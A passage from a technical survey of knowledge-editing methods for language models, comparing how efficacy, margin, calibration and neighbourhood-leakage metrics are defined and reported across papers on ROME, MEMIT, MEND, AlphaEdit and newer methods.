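| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 91.5 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 89.2 |

The four editing methods have nearly the same efficacy score but different magnitudes. The average lead of the new answer's probability over the old answer's is 27 points smaller for MEND than for ROME on the edited prompts and 50 points smaller on the paraphrases. ROME's score drops by less than four points from edited prompts to paraphrases, but its average lead shrinks by about a third.

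An average lead of 97.9 points means that the new answer's average probability was at least 97.9%. For facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in training and stated correctly, the correct token's probability averaged 27.0%, though on a different set of prompts. ROME searches for a vector that makes one answer probable after one prompt, and the efficacy magnitude measures that same probability, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model held the edited facts more firmly.

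### One edit, several verdicts

Suppose an edit is meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and the model assigns these probabilities after "The Louvre is in":

| | Paris | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| After the edit | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Rome now has a higher probability than Paris, so the edit counts as a success, but the magnitude is only 0.02. Accuracy is zero because it requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, and "the" has the highest probability. This score may be too low, since the model could go on to write "the centre of Rome", but it could equally write "the centre of Paris", which would make the score correct.

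The likelihood margin of Rome over Paris rose from log(0.01/0.60) = −4.09 before the edit to log(0.12/0.10) = 0.18 after it, a shift of about 4.3 nats. (One nat, the unit of the natural logarithm, corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.) Rome went from 60 times less likely than Paris to 1.2 times more likely. The edit changed the model a great deal, although its magnitude of 0.02 suggests almost no effect.

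If the efficacy score uses the same probabilities, it is the share of edits with a positive margin. Magnitude and margin treat small probabilities differently. Probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0010 give the same margin as 0.12 and 0.10, but a magnitude of 0.0002 instead of 0.02. A margin can therefore be large even when the model would almost never write either answer.

The shift in the margin has two parts:

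log(0.12/0.01) + log(0.60/0.10) = 2.48 + 1.79 = 4.28

The first part comes from raising Rome and the second from suppressing Paris. Different splits can give the same total. An edit that left Rome at 0.01 and pushed Paris down to 0.0083 would produce the same shift and also count as a success, but the model would have lost the old answer without gaining the new one, and about 98% of the probability would lie elsewhere. An edit that raised Rome to 0.36 and left Paris at 0.30 would also end with the same margin, but the old answer would still be likely. Reporting the two parts separately distinguishes these cases.

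The old answer can keep a high probability even when the prompt states the new one. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of a model that still finds "Illinois Institute of Technology" highly probable when its context contains the edited answer, "University of Michigan". The paper's method therefore explicitly suppresses the old answer by adjusting the probability of the first token.

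Many commercial models return only text, so outsiders can't compute any of these scores. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a score based on the text alone in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*. A response earns half a point for containing the new answer and half a point for leaving out the old one. "The Louvre moved from Paris to Rome" states the new fact but would earn only half a point, because it also contains the old answer. On 300 responses, the score correlated at 0.76 with human ratings of the edits.

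### Margins in practice

zsRE, the older question-answering dataset, has no false answer to set against the new one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, got around this by using whatever the unedited model had answered as the rival. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods and compared the average margin with the percentage of freely written answers that matched the target exactly.

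| Method | Margin, edited prompt | Exact match, edited prompt | Margin, paraphrases | Exact match, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 78.0 | 10.94 | 67.8 |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 72.5 | 6.65 | 64.8 |
| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 58.5 | 0.99 | 49.2 |

The two measures rank the methods in the same order, but a margin can't be converted into a success rate. AlphaEdit's margin on the edited prompts means that the new answer is nearly 1.8 million times as probable as the old one in the geometric mean, yet 22% of its answers failed to match. Some of these may have been correct answers worded differently, which exact matching rejects. The margins of RLEdit and AlphaEdit differ by 6.2 nats, a factor of about 500, but their exact-match rates differ by only 5.5 points. Once the new answer is much more probable than the old one, increasing the margin further has little effect on what the model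 writes. Gu and colleagues caution that margins capture only local shifts in probability.

When margins are averaged over many facts, a few extreme values can dominate the mean. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tracked a similar log-ratio for facts outside the set of edits. In a pilot run, the mean shift was −2.70 and the median −6.06, because the log-ratio rose for facts at the negative extreme and fell for most others. A median or a plot of the whole distribution would show this pattern, which is not visible in the mean alone.

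### Success without accuracy

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, reported success and accuracy side by side. They call a failure to install the new answer UnderEdit and an unwanted change to neighbouring facts OverEdit. In their example, an edit should change the iPad's producer from Apple to Honda. UnderEdit occurs if the model still ranks Apple above Honda, and OverEdit occurs if the edit also changes the iPhone's producer to Honda.

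They made 1,000 CounterFact edits at a time, repeated each experiment with three separate sets of facts, and used only single-token answers. The table gives percentages. PMET is a method closely related to MEMIT. A "pass" is one application of the method to all 1,000 facts.

| Model and method | Passes | Success, edited prompt | Accuracy, edited prompt | Success, paraphrases | Accuracy, paraphrases |
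|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 | 57.0 | 21.7 | 42.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 10 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 70.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 | 92.7 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 75.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 70.3 |

If the new answer is the top prediction, it is also more probable than the old one. The difference between success and accuracy is therefore the share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one but some third token is more probable than both. After one pass of PMET on GPT-2 XL, this share was 35% on the edited prompts. After four passes of MEMIT, it was zero on the edited prompts but still 40% on the paraphrases. Success rates on paraphrases therefore make generalization look much better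 than accuracy does.

UnderEdit arises largely because the weight changes made by MEMIT and PMET only approximately produce the intended internal activations. Baghel and colleagues measured the effect of this approximation by comparing the new answer's perplexity under the ideal activations with its perplexity under the activations the edited weights produce. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives 2 and a probability of 0.001 gives 1,000. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the average gap was about 11,360 after one pass and 0.47 after four. A few edits that left the new answer very improbable could account for most of the first figure. A single answer with a probability of one in ten million would raise the average over 1,000 edits by 10,000.

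Repeating the edit until this gap fell to 1 or less removed nearly all UnderEdit from GPT-2 XL, but did some harm to neighbouring facts. It failed badly on Llama-2-7B with MEMIT. A second pass reduced accuracy on the edited prompts from 91.7% to 14.3% and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to more than 9,000, a sign that the edit had damaged the model as a whole. The success rate fell only to 79.0%, so on its own it would have understated the damage.

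### One name for several measures

Researchers in 2026 still use "efficacy" for different quantities. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) keeps the original two-answer comparison for CounterFact. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison for CounterFact but requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction for zsRE, and reports both under the same column heading. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-answer "efficacy score" and a separate "efficacy", the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first.

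| Source | Dataset | What "efficacy" measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* | CounterFact | New answer more probable than the old one |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | CounterFact | New answer more probable than the old one |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | zsRE | New answer is the top prediction |
| Kwon and colleagues | CounterFact | Share of the new answer's tokens ranked first, under teacher forcing |
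| Gu and colleagues | zsRE | Exact match with or without teacher forcing, or another model's verdict |

Kwon and colleagues applied both conventions to the same edits, which shows how much the choice matters. After MEMIT inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the efficacy score was 96.1% and the token-level efficacy was 83.0%. On paraphrases, the figures were 83.1% and 44.3%. Someone who found the two paraphrase figures in different papers would probably conclude that one editing method generalized far better than the other. Even 44.3% may overstate how well the edits generalized, since the token-level measure gives partial credit and teacher forcing tends to inflate it.

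Kwon and colleagues compare the two answers by average log-probability per token instead of total log-probability. Averaging can change which answer scores higher, as it did for the Volvo B58, so the same edit can succeed under one measure and fail under the other.

### Calibration after editing

The new answer can be the top prediction and still have a probability that doesn't match how often such predictions are right. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested this on five base models and the chat or instruction-tuned version of each, all with three to eight billion weights. They used ROME, MEND and IKE. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. The facts came from zsRE and from a set of counterfactual Wikidata facts, such as one that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen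 of Syria.

Before the edit, they counted the old answer as correct, and afterwards the new one. Confidence was the product of the answer's token probabilities. Besides expected calibration error (ECE), they computed a signed version, the miscalibration score:

MCS = Σ (nᵦ / N) × (confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ)

Without the absolute value, the bins no longer matter, and the sum reduces to average confidence minus overall accuracy. A negative score means the model is underconfident. Adding the score to the accuracy gives the average confidence. The table below shows this average for the base models before and after ROME, on paraphrased prompts from the Wikidata set.

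| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4% → 52.9% | 15.2% → 42.5% | 0.057 → 0.106 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% → 69.0% | 12.7% → 54.7% | 0.127 → 0.143 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5% → 67.3% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 0.038 → 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% → 67.1% | 7.6% → 52.8% | 0.076 → 0.143 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8% → 37.9% | 16.3% → 35.8% | 0.052 → 0.049 |

"Underconfidence" here means that the edited models' confidence was lower than their accuracy. Editing raised confidence steeply in every case, but it raised accuracy more. After the edits, Llama-3.2-3B gave its answers an average probability of 52% and was right 67% of the time.

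After ROME edits, the miscalibration score on these paraphrases fell in all ten models, though the change for Mistral-7B was within the margin of error. On the exact wording of the edit, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in eight of the ten models. MEND's results were erratic, and its edits often failed.

Instruction-tuned models tend to start out overconfident, so the shift sometimes brought them closer to neutral. Llama-2-7B-chat went from 10.4 points overconfident to 3.0. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started almost neutral, and a similar shift left it 12.6 points underconfident.

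However, the models' low accuracy before editing weakens the before-and-after comparison. Confidence can't fall below zero, so a model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy. On zsRE, the unedited models got at most 13.2% of the old answers right, which left them little room to be underconfident. Part of the measured shift therefore comes from this limit. The Qwen2.5 models scored 0% on both datasets before editing, probably more because of the format of their answers than because of what they knew. The finding that edited models are underconfident on paraphrases doesn't depend on this baseline, because it is based on the figures after the edit.

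Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than its rivals, so nothing pushes its probability higher. This doesn't fit all their results. IKE involves no optimization that could stop early, yet Llama-3.2-3B with IKE answered 84.6% of the paraphrases correctly and was still 15.8 points underconfident. The explanation also doesn't easily account for ROME's near-certainty on edited prompts in GPT-2 XL. The underconfidence may instead arise because an edit carries over only partly to new wordings, often making the new answer the most probable one but not highly probable.

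In practice, a help desk that sends automatic replies only when the model's confidence is above a threshold would pass some correctly edited answers to human staff.

### Broken models with passable scores

A two-answer comparison depends on which names the dataset lists for the answers. In the DiCaprio example, an edit could make "United States of America" less probable than "Syria" while the model still answers "American". The edit would still count as a success because the comparison doesn't include "American".

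Low scores can also be misleading. A model that has lost all knowledge of the facts doesn't score zero, because one of the two answers must still be more probable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied long streams of single edits to Llama-3-8B. After editing with MEMIT, the model's CounterFact scores were 50.95% for efficacy, 50.95% for generalization and 49.05% for specificity. On zsRE, where the new answer had to be the top prediction, efficacy was 0.95%.

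The CounterFact figures for efficacy and specificity add up to exactly 100, as one would expect if the broken model's preference between the two answers no longer depended on the subject. Such a model would pass the efficacy test and fail the neighbourhood test whenever it favoured the new answer, and do the reverse whenever it favoured the old one. The broken model also gets a better overall score than the intact, unedited model, with a harmonic mean of the three figures of 50.3 compared with 11.7. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore treat a model as collapsed once its score falls to 60, well above zero.

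Baghel and colleagues found the same pattern with ROME. ROME damaged GPT-2 XL so badly that the new answer was the top prediction for only 1% of the edits, but the success rate was 56%.

A perfect efficacy score doesn't rule out a broken model. Anand made 1,000 successive edits in five combinations of model and method and then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Edit success remained at 100% throughout, but three combinations fell to about the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (27.5%, down from 62.75%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B-Instruct (24.25%) and an aggressive form of fine-tuning on the same Mistral model (21.25%). Anand had estimated the key statistics for AlphaEdit and MEMIT from a fifth of the usual text sample, which may have contributed to the damage in those two cases.

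## Leakage to neighbouring facts

Leakage is any change an edit makes to other facts, apart from the wanted ripple effects. If an edit changes the Louvre's location to Rome, the facts most obviously at risk are others about the Louvre, such as the year it opened. Other facts at risk have a different subject but the same relation and old answer, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris. A fact can also be at risk only because of the text around it. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made the Louvre edit in a small GPT-2 model, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact, the most common test, covers only the second kind of fact, like the Eiffel Tower's location.

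### Neighbourhood prompts in CounterFact

In one CounterFact record, Meng and colleagues change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The record's ten neighbourhood prompts, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", concern eight other people whose mother tongue is French. An editing method that makes the model answer "English" to any question about a mother tongue will fail these prompts.

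The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which P(old) is greater than P(new). The neighbourhood magnitude is the average of P(old) − P(new). Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "French" after the Montesquieu prompt from 0.30 to 0.12 and raises "English" from 0.05 to 0.10. The prompt still counts as a pass, but the old answer's lead has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.02.

In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the magnitude was 5.0 percentage points before editing, 4.2 after ROME and −11.6 after MEND. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact made the new answer more probable than the true one on 100% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of the paraphrases. But it also favoured the new answer on almost all prompts about neighbouring subjects, with a neighbourhood score of 5.5% and a magnitude of −69.9 points.

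### Why a rank-one edit leaks

ROME changes one weight matrix W so that the key k of the edited subject retrieves a new value v. Multiplying the edited matrix W′ by the key k₂ of some other subject shows what happens to that subject:

W′k₂ = Wk₂ + (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first term is the old output. The second term is the leakage. It is the same vector that moved Darrieux from French towards English, scaled by a ratio that depends only on the two keys and on C, the covariance of keys in ordinary text.

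Take k = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, the ratio is the ordinary overlap of the two keys, 0.6, so the second subject receives 60% of the change. Now let C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which means that the two coordinates tend to have the same sign in ordinary text. Then C⁻¹k = (2/3, −1/3), and

ratio = (0.6 × 2/3 − 0.8 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.133 / 0.667 = 0.2

Here C cuts the leakage to a third, but it can increase leakage to other keys. With the same C, the key (0, 1) has a ratio of −0.5, while the identity matrix would leave it unchanged. The ratio also isn't symmetric, since editing k₂ instead would pass 38% of the change to k.

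Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same ratio in *Knowledge in Superposition* and interpreted it geometrically. Whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that keys from ordinary text are spread equally across all directions. The ratio is the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one. An edit therefore leaves another fact completely unchanged only if their whitened keys are at right angles. If a model stores more facts than it has dimensions, their whitened keys can't all be at right angles, and this crowding is called superposition.

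Hu and colleagues computed the ratio for pairs of facts in six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, and found overlap in every layer they examined. The values peaked sharply at zero and had long tails, so most pairs of facts hardly affect each other, but a few overlap strongly. An average over random facts would therefore mostly miss the damage. The keys were closer to perpendicular in larger models.

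A ratio of 0.2 means that a fifth of the vector has leaked, but it doesn't determine how far the probabilities move, because it describes the output of a single matrix. The network adds this output to the hidden state, and all later layers process the sum with attention, normalization and non-linear functions. A shift that changes the answer from French to English for Darrieux may have little effect in the context of another name. The effect also depends on the original probabilities, since a small shift can change the answer when two candidates are almost equally likely but not when one is a hundred times more likely than the other. With MEMIT, which edits several layers, the change to an early layer also alters the keys that reach the later ones.

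### Other facts about the same subject

The formula predicts that the whole change reaches other facts about the edited subject. ROME takes its key at the subject's last token, and a GPT-style model reads from left to right, so the words after "Louvre" can't affect that key. "The Louvre is in" and "The Louvre opened in" therefore have the same key, and the ratio is 1 whatever C is. AlphaEdit's projection can't keep the change from reaching both facts, since no matrix can return two different outputs for the same key. Any protection has to come from the choice of v or from later layers where the change has no effect when the question is about something else. The term in ROME's search that keeps the Louvre a museum covers only one property of the subject.

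*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) tests neighbouring facts with counterfactual edits built from Wikidata. In its introductory example, an edit changes the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and the edited model then also gives Los Angeles as the previous host. A pilot experiment in the paper measured the over-editing rate, which is the share of questions about other relations to which the model gives the edit's new answer. The rate was high for both ROME and MEMIT.

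Besides repeating the new answer, an edited model can get other facts about the subject wrong. The actress Jean Smart was born in Seattle. After ROME changed her occupation to cello teacher in Llama-2, the model gave her birthplace as Hradec Králové in the Czech Republic. After the same edit with MEMIT, it gave Sárvár in Hungary.

The paper's own method, FiNE, edits individual neurons, which are the coordinates of the key vector. It scores each neuron by its activation at the last token of the prompt and by how strongly its output weights favour the old answer, then changes the weights of the highest-scoring neurons. By the last token, the model has processed both the subject and the relation, so the activations can differ between two questions about the same person. The table shows relation specificity, the percentage of questions about the subject's other attributes that the model answers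 as it did before the edit.

| Method | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 49.1 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT | 53.2 | 45.0 | 39.5 |
| PMET | 47.6 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| FiNE | 84.2 | 92.6 | 90.5 |
| FiNE with randomly chosen neurons | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.1 |

The last row weakens the paper's explanation that precise localization protects the other facts. Editing random neurons protected them nearly as well, and slightly better on GPT-J, although the random-neuron edits succeeded less often there (85.6% against 99.8%). Most of the gain probably comes from changing fewer weights. On Llama-3, FiNE modifies about 81,000 weights per edit, compared with 59 million for ROME. Models edited with FiNE also produced somewhat more repetitive text than those edited with ROME.

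Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the damage on RippleEdits, a dataset that pairs each edit with related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. They counted a fact as damaged if GPT-J got it right before the edit and wrong afterwards. Averaged over five editors, the edits damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit had the highest rate, 71.2%, even though its projection is meant to preserve existing knowledge. This is less surprising if many of these facts share the edited subject, as in their example of an athlete's team and nationality.

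Damage rose with the similarity between the edited key and the keys of the facts to be preserved, which is consistent with the formula. The trend was clearest where the preserved keys were close together. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the keys experimentally, so some other difference between the edits could be responsible.

### Leakage through context: CounterFact+

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ in 2023 to test how mentioning the edited subject affects a model's answers about other facts. They put the edit statement in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model is given the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it completes a sentence about Montesquieu's, which is still French. They made one edit at a time with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning. Scores and magnitudes in the table have a maximum of 1.

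| Model and method | Score, CounterFact | Score, CounterFact+ | Magnitude, CounterFact | Magnitude, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
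| GPT-J, ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

On GPT-J, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 with ROME and from 0.82 to 0.40 with MEMIT. It also fell from 0.83 to 0.63 in the unedited model, so part of the drop in the edited models must have a cause other than leakage. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, a tendency of language models to repeat recent words in their input.

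Putting the edit statement before the prompt lowers even the unedited model's score, so each edited model should be compared with the unedited one on the same prompts. On the original prompts, ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model and MEMIT 1 point below. With the edit statement in front, these gaps grew to 30 and 23 points, while the gap for constrained fine-tuning grew from 4 points to 9. The effect of ROME and MEMIT is much larger than the original CounterFact prompts show, though smaller than their raw drops of 46 and 42 points.

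The sizes of the leads support this reading. In the unedited GPT-J, the correct answer's average lead grew from 0.07 to 0.11, even though it led on a smaller share of prompts. The extra sentence probably makes it clearer that a language should come next, which raises the probability of both answers and widens the lead wherever the correct one is ahead. In the two edited models, the average lead fell below zero, which recency bias of the strength seen in the unedited model can't produce.

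The experiment can't separate the effect of the edited subject from that of the new answer, because the added sentence contains both. Reading the new answer might affect an edited model more than an unedited one, even without the subject. A sentence such as "Danielle Darrieux was an actress" would have tested the subject alone. The formula suggests how the subject alone could have an effect: the value at "Darrieux" carries the full change, and attention in later layers can copy it to any token that follows, even if Montesquieu's key doesn't resemble hers.

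The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Constrained fine-tuning had the worst or joint worst score of the edited models on the original prompts, but the best on CounterFact+. The CounterFact+ score may reflect poor generalization, since an edit that has little effect outside its exact wording is less likely to change neighbouring facts. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning made the new answer more probable on only 47.9% of paraphrases.

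### KL divergence

The neighbourhood score and magnitude use two probabilities and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. In Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' example, mentioning the Louvre in the edited model also raised the score of "Vatican", which neither measure would register. They therefore added a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token distributions before the edit, P, and after it, P*:

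KL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w)), summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" at 0.70, "Rome" at 0.01 and "the" at 0.29 before an edit, and at 0.35, 0.01 and 0.64 afterwards. "Paris" is still far more likely than "Rome", so the neighbourhood score doesn't change. The divergence is 0.70 × log 2 + 0 + 0.29 × log(0.29/0.64), or about 0.26 nats. Because the original probabilities weight each term, the measure responds most to tokens that the original model considered likely. It also doesn't show whether a change makes the answer better or worse.

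On GPT-J, adding the edit statement multiplied the average divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, the factors were 22, 31 and 1.3. Recency bias affects this comparison less than it affects the score, because the edited and original models receive the same text and the divergence measures only how their outputs differ.

For ROME on GPT-J with the edit statement, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.000018 over the test prompts, which is too small for the formula above. The magnitude on those prompts differs by 0.23 between the unedited model and ROME's, so on average at least 0.115 of the probability has moved from some tokens to others. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least twice the square of that amount, so its average should be at least 0.026, over a thousand times the reported figure.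 Averaging over the roughly 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary instead of summing would explain the gap and imply a divergence of about 0.9, but the paper doesn't mention such a step. The ratios between its figures are still usable if the calculation was the same throughout, but the figures themselves shouldn't be compared with those of later papers.

### Virtual neighbours

All these tests rely on prompts that someone has to collect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, produced neighbours automatically by adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the network's input. They added the noise to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, and made 6,000 inputs from 2,000 CounterFact prompts. Most of these inputs match no actual text and have no correct answer, so the researchers measured the cosine similarity between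 the final hidden states before and after editing, where 100 means no change of direction.

On GPT-2 XL, this stability was 54.1 for ROME, 65.3 for MEMIT and 67.7 for AlphaEdit. CounterFact's neighbourhood scores for the same three were 52.4, 67.6 and 70.1. Liu, Chen and colleagues interpret the low stability values as drift that conventional benchmarks overlook. But both measures rank all five editors in the comparison in the same order, and their values can't be compared directly because one is a cosine and the other is a percentage of passed prompts. Some of the drift may also be desirable, since an input very close to the edited prompt should produce the new answer.

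The virtual neighbours may be more useful during editing, where they supply examples without extra effort. The same paper adds a term to the search for v that penalizes KL divergence on the noisy inputs. With this term, efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 99.8% and generalization 94.1%, close to AlphaEdit's 99.6% and 95.1%. Liu, Chen and colleagues also report better preservation of other knowledge across several models.

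### Reducing leakage

Leakage is the vector v − Wk multiplied by a ratio that the keys determine. An editor that works on a fixed layer can still use a shorter vector, or one that does less harm where it leaks.

Baghel and colleagues chose a less harmful vector to reduce OverEdit. Their neighbour-assisted method includes one neighbouring fact in the search for that vector. For example, when an edit changes the iPad's producer from Apple to Honda, the method searches for a change to the hidden state that makes "Honda" probable for the iPad but still leaves "Apple" probable for the iPhone when the same change is applied there in full, which is effectively a leakage ratio of 1.

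They then tested neighbouring facts and counted a success only if the old answer was the model's top prediction. With MEMIT, the method raised this success rate, called specificity, from 52% to 86% on GPT-2 XL and from 63% to 81% on GPT-J. Accuracy on paraphrases of the edit fell slightly, from 38% to 36% on GPT-2 XL and from 79% to 75% on GPT-J. But on Llama-2-7B with PMET, the method damaged the whole model. Specificity fell from 70% to 26%, and accuracy even on the edited prompts fell from 96% to 62%. Baghel and colleagues couldn't say what makes Llama-2 vulnerable.

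Huang and colleagues' method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), shortens the vector where leakage is most likely. It plans new values together for the edited fact and for the related facts that should change with it. For each of them it adds a penalty proportional to

(1 + d) × ‖v − Wk‖²

where d is the greatest cosine similarity between that fact's key and the key of any fact to be preserved. The more exposed the preserved facts are, the more a large change costs. Another term keeps the new values of closely related facts from moving too far apart. If the planned values still don't make the new answers probable enough, JNO refuses the edit.

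On RippleEdits with Llama-3-8B, JNO scored 72.4% on relation specificity, against 58.7% for the best of nine other methods. On forgetfulness, which tests whether the model keeps the other correct answers when a relation has several, it scored 63.8% against 49.7%. Removing the exposure penalty lowered these two scores by 16.3 and 19.2 points, so JNO's results on both tests depend heavily on this term. JNO's advantage was much smaller on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, 76.6% against 75.0% for the best rival, as expected if it mainly improves results for facts about the same subject.

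JNO's higher specificity comes with a few failed edits. It refused 3.7% of requests, and its success rate on the edited facts was 96.2%, compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit. Refusing an edit leaves the neighbouring facts unchanged, so refusals could inflate the specificity scores. When JNO accepted every request, it still scored 66.5% and 57.2%, higher than every competing method.

Fine-tuning needs a different remedy because it has no single key and value to plan. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, traced part of its leakage to the usual training objective, which rewards any increase in the new answer's probability, even when that answer is already almost certain. The model can increase the probability of "Rome" by raising its score or by lowering and rearranging the scores of all other tokens. KLOD stops raising the answer's probability once it reaches a set level, 0.85 in the main experiments.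 It also penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens, and any change at earlier positions in the prompt.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "the" 0.20 and "Rome" 0.01 after "The Louvre is in". If an edit raises "Rome" to 0.85, the other tokens' probabilities must sum to 0.15. The ideal result under KLOD keeps those tokens in their old proportions, with about 0.09 for "Paris" and 0.03 for "the", so "Paris" is clearly the second most likely token.

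Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured locality as the percentage of predictions on other prompts that stayed the same. The fine-tuning method LocFT-BF changes the same single matrix using the ordinary objective.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Locality | KL divergence on locality prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 4.81 |
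| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 10.14 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 1.13 |

The last column gives the divergence where the model predicts the answer. KLOD's penalties apply only to the text of the edits, yet they reduced the divergence on other prompts by almost nine tenths. They also weakened generalization, though on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct KLOD improved results on both paraphrases (68.1% against 55.2%) and locality (29.5% against 8.1%). In both models, more than half of the predictions that should have stayed the same still changed. With 3,000 edits in one model, that figure combines leakage from single edits with damage that builds up over many edits.

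## Overwriting of other knowledge as edits accumulate

Researchers study the damage that builds up over many edits by applying the edits one after another to the same model and testing it at intervals, for instance after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

### Three kinds of loss

Each step of such a series starts from the weights left by the previous step and can insert one fact or a batch. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, inserted 8,000 facts one at a time, whereas earlier experiments used 400 batches of 20 or 80 batches of 100. Batch size can greatly affect efficacy. With one editor, Liu, Zhu and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-2 XL and measured an efficacy of 72.4% when editing one fact at a time and 97.1% with batches of 500. On CounterFact, the two procedures differed by only 0.3 points.

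A long series of edits can make a model lose earlier edits, facts unrelated to any edit, or general abilities such as reading comprehension, and each kind of loss needs its own test.

To detect forgetting of earlier edits, researchers have to test those edits again after making later ones. Efficacy measured right after each edit misses the forgetting, and efficacy averaged over the whole series at the end doesn't distinguish it from edits that never worked. A model that kept only the newest 4,000 of 8,000 edits would score 50%, but so would a model that had failed to learn every second edit. Wang and colleagues therefore report a separate score, edited retention, which averages efficacy and generalization over only the earliest edits.

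Researchers repeat the specificity tests at each checkpoint to check whether facts outside the series of edits have changed. They test general abilities with benchmarks such as MMLU or GLUE. GLUE is a collection of language tasks that includes judging whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### How a later edit moves an earlier one

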